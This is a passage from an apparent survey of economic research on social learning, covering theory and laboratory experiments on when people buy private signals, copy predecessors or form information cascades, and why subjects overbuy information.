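In the models with free signals, hiding early choices could prevent a herd. Ghosh finds that herds can form only in an intermediate range of λ, where private learning and learning from others are complements rather than substitutes. Making it harder to see others in that range can reduce both kinds of learning, so Ghosh recommends making private learning cheaper instead.

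### Better signals for everyone

Sato and Shimizu warn that better signals can hurt later agents, and they base this warning on an example in which everyone except the first agent is worse off.

Suppose states H and L are equally likely at first, and an agent who adopts gains 0.25 in state H and loses 0.75 in state L. The agent then needs odds of at least 3 to 1 in favor of H to adopt. A signal either proves the state or is ambiguous. In state L, it is ambiguous 10 percent of the time with either source. In state H, it is ambiguous 40 percent of the time with the worse source and 20 percent with the better one.

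With the worse source, an ambiguous result gives odds of 4 to 1 on H, so the first agent adopts. If she rejects, everyone knows that she has proof of L. With the better source, an ambiguous result gives odds of only 2 to 1, so she rejects, and later agents can't tell whether she had proof of L or an ambiguous result. The first agent's expected payoff is 0.1 with the better source and 0.0875 with the worse one. The second agent's is 0.12 with the better source and about 0.121 with the worse one. That difference is tiny, but every agent after the first does worse with the better source.

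Sato and Shimizu also show how to avoid the problem. A new source is at least as good as the old one for every agent, in every decision, if it proves the truth often enough. A source that gives proof at least 40 percent of the time in each state is enough to replace a signal of accuracy 0.7. An agent with proof acts on it, and an agent whose source gives her nothing can copy the person before her, so the correct action passes down the line even though nobody sees anyone else's evidence.

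## What people buy in laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, economists can set the price of a signal and record what each person knew when deciding whether to buy it. In most of these experiments, people buy more information than the theory predicts.

Kübler and Weizsäcker tested the game in which only the first player should buy a signal and everyone else should copy her. Their subjects bought too many signals. Grebe, Schmid and Stiehler (2006) report in *Do individuals recognize cascade behavior of others* that these subjects bought fewer signals as a run of identical choices continued.

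### Short chains of reasoning

Copying the first player makes sense only if she probably followed her signal. The third player must also judge how the second player interpreted the first player's choice. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimate how well subjects perform each step of this reasoning.

The model assumes that people make errors, and make more of them when less is at stake. One error rate describes how subjects respond to their own expected payoffs. A second describes how they think their predecessors respond, a third how they think their predecessors judged the players before them, and so on. If everyone were fully rational and knew it, all these rates would be zero. If people made errors but judged each other correctly, the rates would all be equal. The estimated error rates rise significantly from one step to the next. Subjects overestimate how often their predecessors err, and after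 a few steps their reasoning is mostly noise.

A player who distrusts her predecessors has more reason to buy a signal. But a player who doesn't realise that her predecessors were copying each other treats every choice in a run as new evidence, so she has less reason to buy as the run gets longer. Together, these misjudgements could explain why subjects bought too many signals but cut back as a run continued.

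Grebe and colleagues tested the second misjudgement separately. Their 39 subjects faced computer players that always made the rational choice, and signals were 60% accurate. In each of 74 situations, subjects stated the most they would pay for a chance to win a prize by guessing the state, but they did not buy signals. Once a cascade has started, further identical choices add no information, so this price should stop rising. For more than two thirds of the subjects, the pattern of prices showed that they had not recognised the cascade.

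Counting every earlier choice as a separate signal can cause a large error. Suppose five computer players have all chosen A and the subject's own signal points to B. Only the first two choices reveal anything about the players' signals, so the probability that A is correct is 0.6. Someone who counts all five choices as separate signals would put it at 0.84.

The same neglect can do harm when signals are free. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) reports an experiment in which each participant estimated the sum of her own signal and all earlier ones. When participants moved one at a time, she only had to add her signal to the previous estimate. In a more complicated arrangement, she also had to subtract some earlier estimates to avoid counting the same signals twice. Few participants did this, and on average they would have done better by reporting only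 their own signals.

### How much distrust is justified

Predecessors do make mistakes, so some distrust is reasonable. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (2019), described below, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues found that 8.2 percent of first players guessed against their own signal, although they had no other evidence. Across 14 earlier cascade experiments, the figure was about 10 percent.

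When signals are 2/3 accurate and the first player's error rate is 8.2 percent, the first player is right 63.9 percent of the time instead of 66.7 percent. A signal is therefore worth 2.7 percent of the prize to the second player. At a price of 5 percent of the prize, she should buy one only if she thinks the first player errs more than 15 percent of the time, which is almost twice the actual rate.

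### Buying when predecessors never err

Kraemer and Weber (2001), in *To Buy Or Not To Buy*, separated distrust from other causes by replacing the predecessors with computers. In their game, six players act in turn and the states A and B are equally likely. Each player sees the probability of A reported by the player just before her. She can then buy a signal for 35 or 45 points before reporting her own probability, and she loses up to 1,000 points in proportion to the square of her error. Half the signals have an accuracy of 0.8. The other half have an accuracy of 0.6 in one version and 0.7 in another, and a buyer finds out which kind she has only after paying.

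This is a responsive decision problem, so a signal always has some value, but buying is worthwhile only when that value exceeds the fixed price. In the version with the weaker signals, a signal is worth 50 points at a public belief of 0.5 and about 23 at 0.8. The investment region runs from 0.29 to 0.71 at a price of 35 and from 0.38 to 0.62 at a price of 45, so one strong result is enough to end buying.

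Sixty business students played with each other at a price of 35. Another 88 each played with five computers, and their instructions said that the computers were perfectly rational. The table includes a separate column for the computer games with the same price and signals as the human games:

| | Human players | Computers, same price and signals | Computers, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,656 | 1,050 | 4,400 |
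| Share in which buying was worth the price | 48% | 36% | 32% |
| Share in which subjects bought | 66% | 61% | 59% |
| Purchases when a signal was worth its price | 91% | 93% | 89% |
| Purchases when it was not | 42% | 42% | 45% |

Subjects rarely failed to buy a signal that was worth its price, but they also bought more than 40 percent of those that were not, whether their predecessors were people or computers. Distrust of human predecessors still had a small effect. At each level of public belief outside the investment region, subjects bought more often after a human's report than after a computer's. The overall rates were equal because human players sometimes reported extreme probabilities, after which subjects bought less.

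Distrust may therefore add to overbuying, but it can't be the main cause in this game. Risk aversion can't be the cause either, because it lowers the value of a signal here. Experience didn't reduce overbuying, since subjects bought as often in the last third of the rounds as in the first.

Subjects bought signals less often as the reported probability approached 0 or 1, but the decline was gradual, even at the edge of the investment region. When a human predecessor reported a probability above 91 percent or below 9 percent, subjects still bought more than 19 percent of the time. If the report was accurate, they were paying 35 points for a signal worth less than 7.

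The mistakes usually reduced players' earnings only slightly. Buying at a belief of 0.8 loses a player about 12 points on average, when she can expect to earn around 840. A student paid about $8 an hour might reasonably not do the calculation.

### Overweighting one's own signal

Subjects who bought a signal also gave it too much weight. Kraemer and Weber measured this in log odds, where a Bayesian would give a weight of 1 to both the predecessor's report and her own signal. In the human games, the average weights were 0.77 on the report and 1.2 on the signal. If the predecessor reported a 0.8 probability of A and a strong signal pointed the other way, a Bayesian's belief in A would be 0.5, but a subject with these weights would have a belief of about 0.36.

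The weights were almost the same in the computer games, at 0.77 and 1.17. Subjects therefore discounted reports even when they had been told that the reports were perfectly rational, so they were probably not allowing for other people's errors.

This bias is large enough to affect whether subjects buy a signal. Suppose a subject expects to use the weights from the human games and values a signal accordingly. At a report of 0.8, the signal would seem worth about 42 points instead of 23, so she would pay 35 for it. At a report of 0.9, it would seem worth about 23, so she would not buy it.

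However, subjects with a stronger bias did not buy many more signals than others. Kraemer and Weber find a link between overbuying and the weight subjects put on their own signal only when they exclude the first two positions. Even then, that weight and the weight on the predecessor's report together explain less than a tenth of the variation in overbuying between subjects. The weight on the predecessor's report has no detectable effect.

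They also object that a biased subject should still have a sharp cutoff, whereas purchases fell gradually. That objection is weaker, because average purchases would also fall gradually if each subject had a different cutoff.

*Information aggregation with costly information and random ordering* (Kraemer, Nöth and Weber, 2000) reports an earlier experiment in which people did differ widely. Players acted in a random order, saw earlier choices and could buy a signal at a fixed price. About half behaved rationally. The rest consistently overvalued the signal, buying too many signals and conforming less than they should have.

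### Random errors and a taste for information

To explain the gradual decline, Kraemer and Weber use a model of random errors. If buying a signal raises a player's expected payoff by x points after the price, she buys with probability

1/(1 + exp(−μx)),

where a higher μ means fewer errors. A player who is exactly indifferent buys half the time. This model fits better than the rational one but predicts too few purchases. It fits much better once they add overconfidence, by assuming that a buyer overestimates the probability of the state her signal favours by a fixed amount.

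In the computer games with a price of 35 and the weaker signals, the combined model predicts that subjects buy 92 percent of the time at a belief of 0.5, 46 percent at 0.8 and 16 percent at 0.9. Kraemer and Weber report that this model accounts for 95 percent of their observations in these games, compared with 70 percent for the rational model.

The good fit is not strong evidence for overconfidence, because the extra term adds the same amount, about 10 points in these games, to the value of a signal at every public belief. A subject who enjoyed getting a signal, and valued that enjoyment at about 10 points, would behave the same way.

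When the price of a signal rises from 35 to 45 points, its estimated extra value rises from about 10 points to about 19. Subjects seem to have acted as if a signal cost about 25 points at either price. A fixed taste for information or a fixed degree of overconfidence doesn't explain this pattern, because neither should grow with the price.

Kraemer and Weber suggest this happened because each subject faced only one price and had nothing to compare it with. But every subject saw both qualities of signal, and at the higher price they bought the better one significantly more often. This suggests that part of the overbuying comes from people not knowing what a signal is worth, and it might shrink with more experience of different prices.

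One result doesn't fit any of these explanations. When the predecessor reported about 80 percent, subjects bought less often when they were later in the line, even though the same report should carry the same information at any position. The pattern was the same when subjects played with computers, so it isn't fully explained by generosity to later players, even though later buyers have fewer successors to help. Subjects may have trusted a report more when more players had contributed to it.

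### Choosing between a signal and other people's guesses

In these experiments, participants see others' choices for free and pay only for private signals. When buying is never worthwhile, any mistake about whether to buy counts as overbuying. Duffy and colleagues avoided this by letting each player see either a private signal or all earlier guesses, but not both. Neither had a price, but choosing one meant missing the other.

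The 128 subjects played in groups of four and in pairs. Each signal was right with probability 2/3, and a correct guess earned £5 if the round was chosen for payment. The second player gains nothing by looking at the one earlier guess, since it can be no more accurate than a signal of her own. Looking at two guesses is no better for the third player, because they either agree or disagree and cancel out. The fourth player should look at the guesses, because the majority of three independent signals is right 74 percent of the time.

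| Position | Predicted choice | Share who chose a private signal |
|---|---|---|
| Second of two | Private signal | 72% |
| Second of four | Private signal | 83% |
| Third of four | Private signal | 41% |
| Fourth of four | Earlier guesses | 16% |

Most third players chose to see the two earlier guesses instead of a private signal. They seem to have reasoned that two pieces of information must be better than one, without considering that the guesses might disagree. Given the errors first players made, a third player who looked at both guesses and followed the first player when the guesses differed would have been right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for a private signal.

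So many third players copied, and so many players made errors, that the earlier guesses were slightly worse than a private signal even for the fourth player. The difference was less than half a percentage point, so her choice hardly mattered, and the third player's choice is better evidence of a bias.

These subjects relied too much on other people, whereas subjects in the standard experiments rely too much on their own information. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the bias towards private information may come from the standard design. The design may explain some of the overbuying, but probably not all of it. Kraemer and Weber's subjects could buy too few signals as well as too many, and they bought unnecessary signals far more often than they missed useful ones.

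Distrust of others can't be universal either. Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in which subjects could see either a private signal or the choices of people who had seen no signal. Subjects looked at those choices about a third of the time, even though they contained no information.

People also differ a good deal. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal*, let the state change over time, so others' guesses could be out of date. In an earlier version of that study, most subjects chose sensibly between those guesses and a new signal. The rest split about evenly between favouring private information and favouring others' guesses.

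In the 2019 experiment, second players chose a private signal more often in groups of four than in pairs, although their own payoffs gave them no reason to. Some may have wanted to help the players after them, or they may have thought differently about a larger group.

### Paying to see what others did

In Çelen and Hyndman's *Endogenous Network Formation in the Laboratory* (2006), 72 subjects received private signals for free but had to pay to see earlier choices, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They played in groups of four for 40 rounds, and a correct choice earned 100 points. A link to an earlier player cost between 0 and 20 points, drawn at random each round, and showed that player's choice along with any choices she had seen. Everyone could see who had linked to whom.

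In one treatment, everyone had a signal of accuracy 2/3, so, as in Kultti and Miettinen's model, the second player should never pay to see the first player's choice. But second players formed links in 121 of 360 rounds, and 96 of those links had a positive cost. In the other treatment, players received a signal only two thirds of the time. Second players who had a signal still formed links about 30 percent of the time.

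For second players without a signal, a link was worth forming if it cost less than about 11 points. They formed one in 49 of 66 cases below that price and in 16 of 50 above it, which is the right pattern but includes many errors. Players with signals also formed fewer links when links cost more.

Links could spread through a group without good reason. In the treatment where everyone had a signal, the odds that the third player formed a link were almost five times as high, at any given cost, if the second player had also paid to look. The third player should have ignored the second player's link, or even taken it as a sign that the second player's choice was less informative.

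When second players in that treatment paid for a link and saw that the first player's choice conflicted with their own signal, they followed it in 35 of 56 cases. In the other treatment, where the first player might have had no signal, they followed it in only 5 of 38. This suggests that second players understood when a choice was less reliable.

Çelen and Hyndman explain both the unnecessary links and the copying by proposing that people care about how their expected earnings compare with those of the person they observe. Adding this motive to the model improves its fit in both treatments. The motive implies a taste for information about other people, not for information in general, so it wouldn't explain why anyone overpays for a private signal.

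The same design tests whether a small charge for looking can improve decisions, as some of the theory predicts. If undecided players toss a coin when looking is free, a small cost should raise the average share of correct choices from 68.5 to 70.4 percent in a group of four where everyone has a signal. Çelen and Hyndman (2012) report in *Social Learning Through Endogenous Information Acquisition* that a small cost did improve results, but that players who formed links often predicted less well because they conformed too much and copied each other's decisions to look.

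### When overbuying helps later players

Buying too many private signals can help a group, because buyers ignore what their signals are worth to others. In Kraemer and Weber's game, a player who buys at a belief of 0.8 pays 35 points for a signal worth about 23 to her. If she reports her new belief accurately, the next player gains about 26 points, which includes the 23 points of extra accuracy and the value of possibly making another purchase worthwhile. This gain is more than the buyer's loss of 12 points, and any further successors add to it.

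The final reports did improve. Kraemer and Weber measured how far the sixth player's report was from certainty of the true state, for the version with a price of 35 and the weaker signals:

| | Human players | One human and five computers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys rationally | 30.1 points | 29.9 points |
| Actual purchases | 24.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Everyone always buys | 14.9 points | 17.1 points |

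The gain was larger when all six players could overbuy than when only one could. Overweighting did not cancel the gain, even though each player could pass an exaggerated report to the next.

Total earnings also fit this account. Subjects who played with computers earned 1.8 percent less than rational players would have, while those who played with other people earned 0.3 percent more. A subject bore the cost of her extra signals, but only in the human groups could they also benefit the people who came after her. The 0.3 percent gain is small enough to be luck, but overbuying did not noticeably reduce the human groups' earnings.

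An extra signal is less likely to help when players choose between two options. Suppose six players choose in turn, and each can buy a signal of accuracy 2/3. If only the first player buys and the rest copy, each player is right two thirds of the time, so the expected number of correct choices is four. If players instead buy and follow signals until one option leads by two choices, and copy after that, the expected number of correct choices rises to 4.36, and the expected number of purchases rises from 1 to about 3.3.

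The group gains overall if a signal costs less than about 16 percent of the prize. At 5 percent, the extra signals cost 0.11 prizes in total and produce 0.36 more correct choices. The second player pays for a signal that doesn't improve her own chances but helps the players after her.

This gain depends on the buyer following her signal and on later players knowing that she did. If the first two players have made the same choice, a signal as accurate as theirs can't change the third player's best choice. If she buys one and copies them anyway, nobody else learns what her signal was. But in Kraemer and Weber's game, every signal could affect the report that the next player saw.

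People can also waste effort by learning the same thing separately, especially if sharing is expensive. In the experiment reported in *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, subjects chose how much information to buy and whom to link with. When links became cheaper relative to information, groups bought less information in total and formed more links. Individuals still had access to about as much information as before, because links gave access to the information itself, and average payoffs rose. When people see only each other's choices, by contrast, buying less information can leave the group less well informed.
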